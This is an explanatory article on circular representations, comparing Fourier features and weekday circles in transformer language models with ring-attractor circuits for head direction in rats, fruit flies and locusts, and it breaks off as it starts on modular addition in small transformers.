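# Periodic representations in transformers and ring attractors in brains

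## Circular variables, head-direction cells and transformers

A circular variable is a quantity that returns to its starting point, such as compass direction, the hour on a clock face or the day of the week. Brains and artificial neural networks both have to represent such quantities, and researchers often find rings inside them. In flies and mammals, the joint activity of head-direction cells, which signal which way the head points, traces a ring. In transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, representations of days, months and ordinary numbers often lie on circles or take the form of sines and cosines. The similarity could arise because there are only a few good ways to represent something that repeats. It could also be superficial, with unrelated mechanisms producing similar plots. Neuroscientists have spent decades learning to tell whether a ring in their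 plots reflects a ring mechanism, and researchers who study the insides of AI models now face much the same problem.

### Why a line is the wrong shape

If a system stores the weekday as a single number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, then Sunday and Monday get the values furthest apart even though they are adjacent days. Averaging also fails for circular variables stored this way. Headings of 350° and 10° average to 180°, which is due south, although both are within 10° of north. And as an animal turns slowly through north, the number storing its heading jumps from 360 to 0, so a little noise near that point can produce the largest error the code allows.

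Rescaling the line does not help. Suppose a continuous rule f gives each heading θ one number. The difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) changes sign when θ turns through half a circle, so it must be zero at some heading, and that heading has the same number as its opposite. A one-number code for direction can avoid this only by jumping somewhere. Two numbers are enough to avoid both problems, because a closed loop fits in a plane. Plebe and Da Lio (2023), in *Bio-inspired circular latent spaces to estimate objects' rotations*, require the representation to return to its starting point after a series of equal increments that add up to a full turn. They built this into an image-processing network whose internal list of R numbers shifts by one place for each R-th of a turn, so that R shifts restore the list exactly.

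The plainest code of this kind places weekday d at the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7), with Monday as 0. The days then lie 51.4° apart on a circle of radius 1, and Sunday is next to Monday. Adding three days is a rotation by 3 × 360°/7, or 154.3°. Friday is d = 4, which puts it at an angle of 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). A rotation by an angle α takes (x, y) to

(x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α),

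and here cos α = −0.90 and sin α = 0.43, so Friday lands on (1, 0), which is Monday. On the number line the same sum gives 4 + 3 = 7, and a further step has to check for the overflow and subtract 7. The rotation needs no such step, and the same four numbers (the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix) serve for all seven days.

A system can find the answer by taking the dot product of the result with each day's point, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. The score depends only on how many days apart the two points are. The margin over the nearest wrong answer is 0.38, but it shrinks quickly as more values are placed on the circle, falling to about 0.002 with 100 values.

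Researchers treat the activity of all the units in a network as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any direction in that space can carry a coordinate, so the two coordinates need not belong to two particular units. A Fourier feature of a quantity x is a pair of directions along which activity varies as cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T), where T is the period, the interval after which the code repeats. The weekday circle is a Fourier feature with T = 7. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of weekdays and months in working language models. The quantity x does not itself have to be circular. Whole numbers increase without end, but their last digits repeat every 10, so a Fourier feature with T = 10 carries the last digit and puts 13 and 23 at the same point.

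### Reading a value from many cells

Neuroscientists usually start with the single cell when they study such codes. A neuron's tuning curve describes how its average firing depends on some variable, and for a direction the curve typically has one peak, at the cell's preferred direction. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that one cell leaves the value ambiguous, because it can respond equally to two values at the same distance on either side of its peak. A second cell with a different peak can resolve the ambiguity.

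For example, suppose four cells have preferred directions φ of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and each fires at 10 + 10 cos(θ − φ) spikes per second when the heading is θ. The 0° cell fires at 15 spikes per second for headings of both 60° and 300°, but the 90° cell distinguishes them, firing at 18.7 for 60° and 1.3 for 300°. We can draw an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, with length equal to its firing rate. The sum of the four arrows is called the population vector. At a heading of 60°, the 0° and 180° arrows sum to 15 − 5 = 10 along one axis, and the 90° and 270° arrows sum to 18.7 − 1.3 ≈ 17.3 along the other, so the population vector points at 60°.

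The sum works for any number N of evenly spaced cells from three upwards. If each fires at b + k cos(θ − φ), the baseline b cancels, since equal arrows spread evenly round a circle add up to nothing, and what remains is

(Nk/2) × (cos θ, sin θ).

That is a Fourier feature of the heading with a period of 360°. In this idealised case, the neuroscientist's population vector and the interpretability researcher's pair of sine and cosine directions are the same object, and much of the comparison between the two fields depends on this equivalence.

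Real tuning curves are seldom pure cosines, and their shape affects the shape of the ring. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider two neurons with sinusoidal tuning. When the curves are 90° apart, their joint activity traces a perfect circle as the variable goes round; a wider offset turns the circle into an ellipse. With many cells and narrow bell-shaped curves, the path still closes but bends through many dimensions, and no two-dimensional projection captures most of it. A closed one-dimensional curve like this, traced by the activity of many units as a circular variable changes, is called a ring manifold.

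The population vector comes from work on arm movements. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight targets around it in three dimensions, and recorded 282 neurons in the motor cortex. The cosine formula fitted 224 of them. Each of these cells was broadly tuned, changing its rate for movements in almost any direction, so the direction of a reach was hard to tell from one cell alone. But the true direction generally fell inside the 95% confidence cone around the population vector, which is the sum of all 224 arrows.

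The population vector can also be tracked over time. In *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989), a monkey had to move its arm 90° counterclockwise from the direction of a light. During the reaction time, the vector rotated gradually from the light's direction to the movement's, at about 732° per second. However, experimenters calculate this vector by summing the cells' contributions. An accurate vector shows that the information is present across the cells, but not whether anything downstream in the brain reads it that way.

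### Head-direction cells

Head-direction cells carry the best-known code for a circular variable in mammals. James Ranck reported them in 1984, and Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) measured them in detail in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*. Rats searched for food pellets in a cylinder 76 cm across while electrodes recorded from the postsubiculum, an area connected to the hippocampus, and an overhead camera tracked two small lights on the head. Of 239 cells, 61 fired rapidly only when the head pointed in one direction. In the 24 cells that the team tracked closely, firing rose from near zero to a peak and fell again over a range of directions that averaged 83°, with peak rates from 6 to 115 spikes per second. Firing depended little on where the rat was in the cylinder or whether it was eating, grooming, running or sitting still. The cells' preferred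 directions did not tend to cluster, so together they covered the whole circle.

A white card on the cylinder wall was the only deliberate landmark. In the companion paper, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) moved the card around the wall, and the cells' preferred directions turned with it by nearly the same angle. When they removed the card, the cells fired as strongly as before, but the preferred direction turned by at least 24° in 8 of 13 cells. The team twice recorded two cells at once, and both times the two preferred directions turned together after every change. Two pairs are a small sample, but this observation matters most for a ring because it suggests that the population keeps its internal order while rotating as a whole relative to the room.

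That order is not visible in the rat's tissue. Two pairs of cells recorded on a shared electrode had preferred directions 96° and 150° apart, which gives no sign that nearby cells prefer similar directions. In the fruit fly's ellipsoid body, by contrast, the neurons that track heading physically form a ring, as Plebe and Da Lio describe, and one patch of activity, called a bump, moves round it as the fly turns.

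Later work found head-direction cells outside the postsubiculum. *Allocentric directional processing in the rodent and human retrosplenial cortex* lists several of these areas, including the anterior thalamus, the lateral mammillary nuclei and the retrosplenial cortex. The 1990 papers cover only the horizontal plane. Williams, Street and colleagues (2026) extend the account to three dimensions in *Head direction cells use a head-referenced dual-axis updating rule in 3D space*.

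Unlike a simple sensory response, head-direction cells keep working when the senses supply no direction. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from insects and rodents that the signal persists without visual cues and that the animal's own movements update it. Adding up self-motion in this way, called path integration, accumulates error, so the estimated heading drifts until a landmark corrects it.

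### What happens inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of some thousands of numbers, and this vector begins the token's residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the result as parallel streams, one at each position in the input. Every layer reads from the streams and adds something back. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set it out, a layer makes two additions to a stream x, leaving aside some rescaling:

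x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it scores the relevance of the current token and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the information at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to predict the next token.

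In a single pass, a transformer runs each layer once, in a fixed order, and each layer has its own weights. It therefore has no loop that would let its activity settle into a steady state. A recurrent network's activity can settle because the network applies the same connections repeatedly.

Researchers can inspect every number inside a model, and they can look for circular representations with probes or principal component analysis (PCA). A probe is a small predictor, often a linear one, trained to recover some property from a model's activations. To look for a weekday circle, researchers would train one probe to predict the cosine of the day's angle and another to predict the sine. PCA needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often look for rings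 by plotting the first two components, but these plots can miss one. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that each named a clock time and a weekday. The first component followed the clock time almost entirely, and the weekday ring lay in the second and third.

Patching and steering go further because they change the model's activations rather than only describing them. In patching, researchers replace part of the activation from one input with the same part from another. Suppose a model answers "Friday" when asked what day is three days after Tuesday. If copying in part of the activation from the same question about Friday, at the right place, changes the answer to "Monday", then that part carried the day the model was adding to. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to an activation, or otherwise alter it,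 to change the value it represents. The new value need not come from a real input, which makes steering more flexible than patching but also easier to misinterpret.

### Shape, function and dynamics

Saying that a system "has a ring" can mean at least three things. The claim may be about shape, that activity forms a ring manifold. It may be about function, that the system uses the position on the ring to compute something. Or it may be about dynamics, that the ring is stable, so activity returns to it after a disturbance. The term "ring attractor" is used in the dynamical sense, for a recurrent network with a ring of stable states. Activity can move along this ring and returns to it when disturbed.

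Probes and PCA can show the shape of a representation, but they can't establish its function. Zhang and colleagues state that a property can be easy to decode from a model that doesn't use it. A ring in a plot also doesn't show what produced it. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) observe that such curves and surfaces arise both from variation in stimuli and from variation in a network's internal recurrent dynamics. If a camera films a dial turning through 360°, the pixel values trace a closed loop without any computation.

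Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention, and some interventions are inadequate. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims that researchers tend to conflate: that a feature tracks a concept, that editing it changes behaviour, that its natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour, and that the model's own computation depends on it. Che and Li tested a published feature that responds to names a model does not know. Pushing it hard makes the model decline to answer, but the published steering used a vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself. When Che and Li copied in values that the feature takes on real inputs, they reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference in behaviour. The feature can therefore control the behaviour, but it explains little of it. Until someone repeats the experiment with naturally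 occurring values, the same doubt applies to a weekday circle that a researcher can steer.

The test for dynamics is to disturb the system and observe its response. Chen and colleagues distinguish disturbances along a ring attractor from disturbances off it. A push along the ring moves the bump to a new heading, where it stays because all positions on the ring are equally stable. A push off the ring distorts the bump, and the recurrent connections restore it. The attractor therefore preserves the bump's shape but not the heading it represents, which is why the heading drifts in the dark while the bump remains intact.

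A model by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimalistic Representation Model for Head Direction System*, shows how far apart these claims can come. It represents heading as a vector v of non-negative values and learns a matrix B that updates the vector after a small turn dx:

v(x + dx) = v(x) + B v(x) dx

After training, PCA shows a clean ring, and individual units have bell-shaped tuning curves like those of real head-direction cells. The model uses the ring for path integration, and its repeated updates track heading through a series of turns reasonably well. The update equation does not make the ring an attractor, although Zhao and colleagues take it to mirror the attractor dynamics of biological circuits. When dx is zero, the update returns any v unchanged, so nothing pulls a stray state back to the ring. In their tests, errors grew from step to step unless a separate procedure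 kept decoding the heading and replacing the vector with a clean copy.

The distinction matters more for transformers than for brains, because a rat's head-direction circuit must hold its heading over time, whereas a transformer can recompute a position on the circle from its input. The circuit has no record of past turns from which to recompute the heading, so if the signal decays in the dark, the heading is lost until a landmark reappears. In a question about three days after Friday, a transformer's attention can return to the token "Friday" from any later position, and the model can work out the day's place on the circle again in every pass. Similarly, if a text says which way someone faces and then lists forty turns, all forty remain available at once. The model may add them up wrongly, but it does not have to maintain a running total from one turn to the next.

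## How a ring attractor is wired

To remember a heading in the dark, a circuit has to keep some of its neurons firing after the input that started them has stopped. Theorists worked out a wiring plan for this in the 1990s, before anyone could trace the connections in an animal's head-direction circuit. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues proposed one of the simplest versions in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*. Their model arranges head-direction cells in a circle by preferred direction, although the cells in a rat's brain do not lie in that order. Neighbours on the circle excite each other strongly, and distant cells inhibit each other. The only pattern that can then last is a single cluster of active cells, called the bump, with all the others nearly silent. If two clusters form, each suppresses the other until only one remains.

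### Why the bump stays

A rate equation makes the plan exact by following the activity of each neuron through time. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use this version for N neurons with evenly spaced preferred directions:

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [J₀ + J₁ cos(θⱼ − θₖ)] rₖ + c

Here hⱼ is the input activity of neuron j and θⱼ is its preferred direction. The firing rate rₖ of neuron k equals hₖ when hₖ is positive and is zero otherwise. The −hⱼ term makes activity fade over about τ (0.1 seconds in the simulations) unless something replaces it. The constant c drives every neuron equally, so it carries no information about direction.

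The expression in square brackets is the strength of the connection from neuron k to neuron j. J₀ is negative and makes every neuron inhibit all the others equally. J₁ is positive and adds a term that depends on the angle between the two neurons' preferred directions. This term is excitatory for neurons less than 90° apart and inhibitory for neurons further apart.

The sum is simpler than it looks. Adding up rₖ cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all the neurons gives the length of the population vector times the cosine of the angle between θⱼ and the vector's direction, ψ. If P is that length divided by N, and R is the average firing rate, a settled network satisfies

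hⱼ = c + J₀R + J₁P cos(θⱼ − ψ)

So the network's own connections compute the population vector, which experimenters normally calculate from outside. Each neuron's input is largest when its preferred direction matches ψ. The neurons near ψ fire, reproducing the same population vector. The uniform inhibition J₀R lowers every neuron's input equally, so the input to neurons on the far side of the ring falls below zero and they go silent.

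In a very large ring, the bump reproduces itself when its half-width w, in radians, satisfies

J₁ (w − ½ sin 2w) = 2π

The bump is 180° wide when J₁ = 4 and about 113° wide when J₁ = 12. If J₁ is below 2, no bump can sustain itself. The inhibition controls the bump's height, and at J₁ = 4, doubling J₀ halves that height. If activity rises too far, the inhibition also rises and brings the activity back down.

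The angle ψ does not appear in the condition for the width, so a bump that can persist at 20° can persist equally well at 21° or 200°. This follows from translation symmetry, which means that the weight between two neurons depends only on the difference between their preferred directions. In *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, for example, the connection between the north and north-east neurons must be as strong as the one between the south and south-west neurons. Such weights form a circulant matrix, in which each row repeats the row above it shifted by one place, and sines and cosines are the natural components of any such matrix. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*, the same symmetry fixes the angle between the preferred directions of any two cells. This agrees with recordings by Taube and colleagues, in which the preferred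 directions of pairs of rat cells turned together whenever the landmark moved.

Eigenvalues measure how fast a small disturbance to the bump grows or shrinks. Chen and colleagues explain that the eigenvalue for sliding the bump along the ring must be exactly zero, while those for disturbances off the ring must have negative real parts. An eigenvalue of exactly zero is hard to achieve in living tissue. Skaggs and colleagues expected small departures from symmetry to do little harm, but warned that large ones would leave the bump strongly attracted to a few angles.

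### How turning moves the bump

If an outside input excites the cells on one side of the bump, the bump moves towards that side, and it moves faster when the input is stronger. Noorman and colleagues obtain this effect by adding a term v sin(θⱼ − θₖ) to the square bracket, where v represents the turning speed. Each active neuron then excites its neighbours on one side a little more and those on the other side a little less. In a large ring the bump keeps its shape and moves at

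dψ/dt = v / (J₁τ)

With J₁ = 4, τ = 0.1 seconds and v = 0.5, the speed is 1.25 radians per second, or about 72° per second. Doubling v doubles the speed, and this proportionality lets the ring add up turns correctly.

The sine works because, apart from its sign, it is the slope of the cosine. Adding a small amount of a curve's own slope to the curve slides it sideways. Zhang's 1996 theory of the head-direction system extends this to a rule for any symmetric weight profile w, which becomes w + α dw/dθ. The bump then travels at a speed of α/τ without changing shape. *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network* tests the rule on 500 simulated neurons whose weights include a cos 2θ term. Such a ring can hold either one bump or two on opposite sides, and the rule moves either pattern. The weight profile therefore determines whether a ring is limited to a single bump.

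An animal cannot rewrite its synapses every time it turns its head, so the circuit needs extra cells to apply the asymmetric term during a turn. Skaggs and colleagues add two groups of rotation cells, one for left turns and one for right. Each rotation cell receives excitation from the head-direction cell for the same angle and from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear. Its threshold is high enough that it fires only when both inputs arrive together. A right-turn cell excites the head-direction cells just to its right. When the rat turns right, only the right-turn cells at the bump become active. They pull the bump to the right, and the head-direction cells at its new position excite the next rotation cells.

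A little trigonometry shows that two such groups can supply the sine term. Suppose that one group's outputs land an angle δ ahead of their inputs and the other's land δ behind, and that turning raises the strength of the first from b to b + v and lowers the second to b − v. For two neurons separated by an angle x, the combined weight is

(b + v) cos(x − δ) + (b − v) cos(x + δ) = 2b cos δ cos x + 2v sin δ sin x

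The cosine part helps hold the bump, and the sine part moves it at a rate proportional to v. When the head is still, v is zero and the two pulls on the bump cancel. *Cognitive Mapping Based on Conjunctive Representations of Space and Movement* uses a related design to track a robot's heading. This design puts the offset directly into the weights, which have the form J₀ + J₁ cos(θ − θ′ − ν′). The size of the shift ν′ depends on which velocity the sending unit represents.

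The turning signal must be just strong enough to move the bump at the speed of the head. If the bump moves at 95% of that speed, one full turn in the dark leaves the compass 18° out. Skaggs and colleagues therefore include cells that respond to a visual feature at a particular angle to the head, and let their connections to the ring change with experience. A connection strengthens when the visual cell and a head-direction cell are strongly active together, and weakens when the visual cell is active without the other. A distant landmark always lies in nearly the same compass direction, so its connections become strong and precise, while a nearby one changes direction as the rat walks about, so its connections stay weak and spread out. The rule also explains why a white card on a cylinder wall had much weaker control over head-direction cells in rats that experimenters had disoriented before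 each training session. Those rats would have experienced the card at a different internal heading every time.

### The fly's compass circuit

Skaggs and colleagues could cite rat cells with the right responses, but could not show how those cells were connected. Researchers could identify the connections in the fruit fly because they can label, record and silence individual types of its neurons. The fly's compass neurons, the E-PG neurons, form the ring in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of a central brain region called the central complex. Each E-PG neuron collects signals in one of 16 wedges of the doughnut and carries them to the protocerebral bridge, which is shaped like a bicycle handlebar. One bump in the ellipsoid body therefore produces two in the bridge, one on each side of the brain.

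Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, identified a second type of neuron, the P-EN neurons, which carry signals from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body. Each P-EN neuron returns the signal to a place next to the wedge where the E-PG signal began. Neurons from the left side of the bridge shift it clockwise, and those from the right side shift it counterclockwise. These are the two offset groups that the theory calls for. When the fly turns, one group becomes more active and moves the bump around the ellipsoid body in the opposite direction to the turn, much as a compass needle turns relative to its case.

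To test this, the team recorded from flies walking on a floating ball with their heads fixed. They imaged P-EN activity in a pair of structures called the noduli, where the left and right groups are easy to tell apart. In ten flies walking in darkness, the difference between the two sides followed the fly's turning speed with an average correlation of 0.65, and forward speed had little effect. In separate recordings, 12 single P-EN neurons fired on average 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in one direction than in the other. Their spikes came about 120 milliseconds after the peak of the turn, so the neurons signal turns rather than cause them.

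The same neurons also responded to heading, as rotation cells should. Turning changed their membrane voltage by about the same amount at every heading, but it changed their spiking much more when the fly faced the neuron's preferred heading. This fits the mechanism of Skaggs and colleagues, in which the heading and turning inputs add together and the neuron spikes only if their sum crosses a threshold. The fly's neurons still responded weakly to turns at other headings, so their threshold is softer than in the theory.

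Imaging both cell types at once showed the P-EN bump ahead of the E-PG bump in the ellipsoid body during turns. The lead was about 21° at turning speeds of 150–180° per second, but swapping the fluorescent markers between the two cell types reduced it to about 7°, so its true size is uncertain. In dissected brains, activating P-EN neurons with light reliably excited the E-PG neurons. In the other direction, strong activation of E-PG neurons excited the P-EN neurons, but weaker activation sometimes excited them, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes had no effect, which suggests that other cells intervene.

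Turner-Evans and colleagues then built a model in which the E-PG neurons have no ring attractor of their own, and the loop through the P-EN neurons sustains the bump. The model predicts that weakening the output of the P-EN neurons should shrink the bump and make it move less. When the team blocked that output in flies with a heat-sensitive mutation, the bump was weaker than in control flies, but it often drifted. The experiment supports a role for P-EN neurons in keeping the bump strong and stable, but it doesn't show how much other cells contribute to moving it.

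### What the connectome added

Most of this wiring had been inferred from light microscopy, which can show that one neuron's output branches overlap with another's input branches, but not whether the two form synapses. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, traced the synapses in electron microscope images of one female fly's brain. A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses between them, and theirs covered the roughly 3,000 neurons of the central complex. In it, the compass neurons are part of a recurrent network with the layout expected of a ring attractor. They also connect to interneurons within the bridge whose wiring seems suited to giving the bump a sinusoidal shape before it reaches other cells.

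*Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023) describes how the map changed some details of earlier models. The E-PG neurons make strong connections among themselves, so the local excitation of the 1990s theory exists within the compass population. Modellers had thought that a third cell type, the P-EG neurons, held the bump in place by returning signals from the bridge to the same part of the ellipsoid body, but the P-EG neurons' connections to the E-PG neurons turned out to be very weak.

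The broad inhibition has two possible sources. Ring neurons send branches all the way round the ellipsoid body and inhibit every compass neuron. Delta7 neurons, the interneurons of the bridge, inhibit some compass neurons more than others. In earlier models, each Delta7 neuron collected signals from 16 of the bridge's 18 compartments, but Chang and colleagues found that its input branches cover only six to eight. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (Stentiford, Knight and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit in which Delta7 neurons most strongly inhibit the compass neurons opposite the bump. This inhibition follows a negative cosine, whereas inhibition from the ring neurons is closer to the uniform term J₀.

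Chang and colleagues compared two sources of inhibition, ring neurons and Delta7 neurons, by simulating 176,400 combinations of connection strengths for each. A combination passed if the bump followed a moving visual cue and then moved in both directions in the dark. More combinations passed with ring neurons than with Delta7 neurons, and the Delta7 versions produced wider bumps. Real flies have both, and Stentiford and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit with both is more stable than one with either alone.

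Ring neurons also carry visual information to the compass neurons. Some respond to features in particular parts of the visual field, and each one connects to every compass neuron. Modellers propose that learning at these synapses links each view to a heading, much as Skaggs and colleagues proposed for the rat, except that the fly's visual neurons inhibit the compass neurons. The model by Stentiford and colleagues learned such a mapping from videos of outdoor scenes with walking people and moving leaves, and used it to track heading without any turning signal.

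A connectome does not, however, show how strongly each synapse acts. Chang and colleagues tried setting the strength of each connection in proportion to its number of synapses, and every model failed. The counts varied even within one type of connection, with averages from 1 to 45 between different groups of E-PG and P-EN neurons. The Delta7 models also failed when they included three Delta7 neurons whose branches break the regular order, so the team left them out. The electron microscope images also could not reveal gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. The connectome confirms that the right cells connect in roughly the right pattern, but modellers still have to choose connection strengths that make the attractor work.

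### An open ring in the locust

A ring attractor does not need a physical ring. The fly's ellipsoid body is shaped like a doughnut, but the desert locust's is a crescent with two separate ends, and the locust's bridge has 16 compartments where the fly's has 18. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) traced which neurons could excite which in both insects and redrew the results as network diagrams, which both formed closed rings with eight repeating units. The locust's ring closes differently from the fly's. Its compass neurons at the middle of the bridge reach across the midline, and its P-EN neurons shift their signals by only half a unit, so the signals also return to the compass neurons they came from.

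The team then simulated both circuits, using an optimisation program to find connection strengths that would hold a bump. When the simulated visual cue jumped to a new angle, the fly's bump settled there in about half the time the locust's did. The fly's bump tended to vanish from one place and appear in another, whereas the locust's slid across. Pisokas and colleagues then gave the fly model the locust's pattern of Delta7 inhibition. This made it about as slow as the locust model, so the fly's broader inhibition accounted for its speed.

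When the team added random errors to the connection strengths, the locust circuit kept a stable bump at error levels that destabilised the fly circuit. It also did better than the hybrid, which Pisokas and colleagues attribute to extra feedback from P-EN neurons that the hybrid lacks. They link the difference between the fly and locust circuits to behaviour, since fruit flies make very fast turns in flight, whereas locusts migrate and have to keep one heading for a long time.

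The speed comparison depends on an assumption that the connectome later undermined. Pisokas and colleagues gave the fly's Delta7 neurons input from across the whole bridge, which made their inhibition nearly uniform, but Chang and colleagues found much narrower coverage. When Pisokas and colleagues varied the width of the inhibition in either model, narrow inhibition made the bump slide and wide inhibition made it jump. Whether the real fly's bump moves fast may therefore depend on how much uniform inhibition its ring neurons add, and the 2020 model left those neurons out. The fly model also relied on the P-EG connections that proved to be very weak.

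Neither model integrated perfectly, because the bump's speed rose exponentially with the strength of the turning signal, whereas accurate path integration requires it to rise in proportion. The connection strengths for both species came from a search for values that work, so the simulations show that the anatomy can support a ring attractor, but not that the animals use those values. *Integration of optic flow into the sky compass network* presents a later locust model whose connection strengths also came from a search, in this case for values that make a bump centred on any column of the bridge reproduce itself at the next time step.

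### How few neurons are enough

The argument that every angle is equally stable assumed a very large ring. With only a few neurons, each one that joins or leaves the bump noticeably changes the total excitation, so the bump cannot slide smoothly around the ring. Theorists picture this as an energy landscape in which activity moves downhill. An infinite ring has a flat valley all the way round, whereas a small ring was expected to have a row of dips, each trapping the bump at a particular angle.

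A small compass should therefore have three faults. The bump should drift to the nearest dip when the animal stands still, slow turns should fail to move it, and during faster turns it should speed up and slow down as it passes each dip. Several of the fly models show such faults. In the simulation by Turner-Evans and colleagues, the bump stuck at individual P-EN neurons unless the fly turned faster than about 15° per second. In both models by Pisokas and colleagues, the bump settled at one of a few angles within three seconds after the cue disappeared.

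The expected faults did not appear in real flies. Noorman and colleagues imaged the compass neurons of ten flies in darkness and compared the bump's position at the start and end of each pause in walking. The changes clustered around zero, and the bump sometimes stayed in place for several seconds. It did not tend to collect at the eight or sixteen angles expected from the circuit's repeating units. In several flies it also followed slow turns without sticking. The measurements are limited because turning a ball with the head fixed is not normal walking and the fluorescent signal is slow.

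Noorman and colleagues then asked whether their equation could avoid the dips in a small network, and found that it can if J₁ has exactly the right value. For N neurons there are N − 3 such values, one for each possible number n of active neurons from 2 to N − 2:

1/J₁ = 1/4 + (1/2N) [m + sin(2πm/N) / sin(2π/N)], where m = n − N/2

With six neurons, the formula gives 12, 4 and 2.4 for bumps of two, three and four active neurons, respectively. At each of these values, the landscape is flat at every angle.

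The smallest case is simple enough to work through by hand. Take four neurons with preferred directions of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The formula gives one value, J₁ = 4. Since the equation divides the weights by N, the cosine part then gives each neuron a connection of strength 1 to itself, 0 to its two neighbours and −1 to the neuron opposite. Let J₀ be −20 and c be 1, and suppose that the heading lies between 0° and 90°, so that only those two neurons are active. Each one's excitation of itself exactly replaces what it loses through the −hⱼ term. What remains is the constant input and the shared inhibition, and these balance when

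1 − 5 (r₀ + r₉₀) = 0

So the two rates must add up to 0.2, but the equation does not fix how the total is split. Rates of 0.2 and 0 represent 0°, rates of 0.1 and 0.1 represent 45°, and every split in between persists equally well. For example, rates of 0.15 and 0.05 represent about 18°. If a disturbance raises both by 0.02, the inhibition lowers them equally until they add up to 0.2 again, which restores the original heading. If a disturbance instead lowers the first rate by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05, the total does not change, so nothing corrects the shift and the network now represents 45°.

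Two neurons thus store a continuous range of values along a straight line, called a line attractor. When the heading passes 90°, the 0° neuron falls silent just as the 180° neuron becomes active, and the next line begins. With four neurons, four lines join end to end in a closed loop, which is a square rather than a circle. In a larger network of N neurons, the ring likewise consists of N line attractors, joined where one neuron enters the bump and another leaves it. Three neurons could in principle make a ring, since two can make a line attractor, but with cosine-shaped weights the minimum is four.

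The four-neuron case also shows why the tuning has to be precise. If J₁ is 4.2, each neuron replaces 105% of what it loses, and any difference between the two rates grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every two seconds, so the bump slides towards the nearer preferred direction. If J₁ is 3.8, the difference shrinks at the same rate, and the bump slides to the midpoint at 45°. A 5% error in J₁ therefore gives a compass that should be continuous four favoured headings.

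Noorman and colleagues derive the size of these errors for any N. Between two of the special values, the ring divides into alternating stretches, some that pull the bump towards a stable angle and some that push it away from an unstable one. With six neurons and J₁ = 3, each stretch is 30° wide. In a stable stretch the bump moves towards the centre at 2.5 times its distance per second, so at the edge, 15° away, the pull is about 37° per second. A turning signal that would move the bump more slowly than that leaves it stuck. Above this threshold v*, the bump goes all the way round but unevenly, with a ratio of slowest to fastest speed of roughly

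(v − v*) / (v + v*)

At twice the threshold, the bump still moves three times as fast in some places as in others.

The formulas also show how precisely a small compass must be tuned. To keep the drift of a six-neuron network below 0.1 radians (about 6°) per second, J₁ must lie within about 3% of its special value of 4. To keep the drift below 0.001 radians per second, or about 3° per minute, it must lie within about 0.03%. The permitted error grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and larger networks also have more special values. Noise makes the bump wander even in a perfectly tuned network, but resistance to noise also grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For a given network, the larger special values produce narrower bumps and make the network more robust to both mistuning and noise.

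It is not known whether flies achieve such tuning. Noorman and colleagues suggest that the synapses between compass neurons could adjust the local excitation. They also note that the recorded bump drifted less than their noisy model predicts, and that properties of the individual neurons might explain this. Large rings have the same problem, because random differences between synapses can create dips in them too. The study therefore removes a reason to think the fly's circuit is too small to be a ring attractor, but it does not show how the fly keeps its connections in balance.

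### The missing map in mammals

When Noorman and colleagues published their study in October 2024, nobody had measured which cells excite or inhibit which others in the corresponding mammalian circuit. The evidence for a ring attractor in mammals comes from how the cells behave, and on that basis Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 review, describe the rodent system as functionally equivalent to the insect one. Skaggs and colleagues had already pointed to cells in the rat's postsubiculum and retrosplenial cortex that fire for a particular combination of heading and turning direction, as rotation cells should.

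The insect work also shows why recordings alone could not reveal the wiring of a mammalian population, even if they established that it had the dynamics of a ring attractor. The bump can persist through connections among the compass neurons or through a loop with a second population, and the inhibition can come from one cell type or another. Noorman and colleagues add that other weight profiles, including learned ones, can produce the same ring.

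## How small transformers add on a circle

Researchers can read the exact strength of every connection in a small artificial network, which they can't do in a mammal's brain. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used such a network to work out how a transformer does addition modulo 113. The model receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Clock arithmetic is the same operation with 12 in place of 113.

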